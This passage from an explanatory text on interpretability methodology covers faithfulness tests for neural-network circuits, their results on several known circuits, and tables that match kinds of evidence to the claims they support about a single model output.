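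Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the model about as often as it scores lower.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

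| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary circuit and about half from the years circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

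All four discovered circuits did better on the comparisons with random circuits. The Mary circuit and the circuit for years matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

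Damage after removal can be a poor measure, though. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed connections' values with values from altered prompts, removing the Mary circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. Judging the circuit only by that damage would have overrated it. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant difference or relationship. They didn't study how often a bad circuit would pass, and with few prompts one might pass easily. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a circuit can pass even if it describes every output badly.

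### What one may say about a single output

Researchers can run a matched control on the prompt they want to explain. Suppose erasing a direction lowers the probability of an answer from 80% to 30%. They then erase 99 scrambled directions one at a time, adjusting each edit to the same size, and only two lower the probability that far. By the formula above, p̂ is 3/100, so the effect is unusual for directions of this kind on this prompt. If 40 had lowered it that far, the answer would still have depended on the activation, but researchers would have little reason to think that the concept assigned to the direction explained the answer.

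A direction that outperforms one trained on scrambled labels may still not represent the intended concept. A second concept that occurs alongside it in the training examples would have produced the same direction, and scrambling removes the link between the labels and both concepts.

Joshi and colleagues similarly match their wording to the evidence in their refusal example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, we can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. A test on one jailbroken prompt can support the claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse that prompt, but not that the change would work on others.

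The table applies the same approach to a component's part in one output. "This run" means the run that produced the output.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence about this output |
|---|---|
| Steering with the component produces the behaviour in other runs | The component could have produced this output. |
| A probe that beats randomised networks reads a concept from the component in this run | Information about the concept was probably present when the model produced this output. |
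| Steering works in other runs, and the component was active in this run | The component was active and could have produced this output. |
| A circuit reproduces this output with everything else ablated | The circuit could have produced this output by itself. |
| Ablating the component makes the behaviour rarer over many runs | The component makes such outputs more common, and the chance that this one depended on it lies between calculable bounds. |
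| The component's direct contribution to the logits in this run is positive | The component directly favoured this output by this amount. |
| Ablating the component on this prompt lowers the output's probability | The component made this output more likely than it would have been at this baseline. |
| The same ablation, with matched controls that have much less effect | The component made this output more likely, given this baseline, and probably because of the information it carried. |
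| Ablating the component on this prompt changes the output, if necessary with backup components held at their actual values | The component was a cause of this output, given this baseline and what stayed fixed. |
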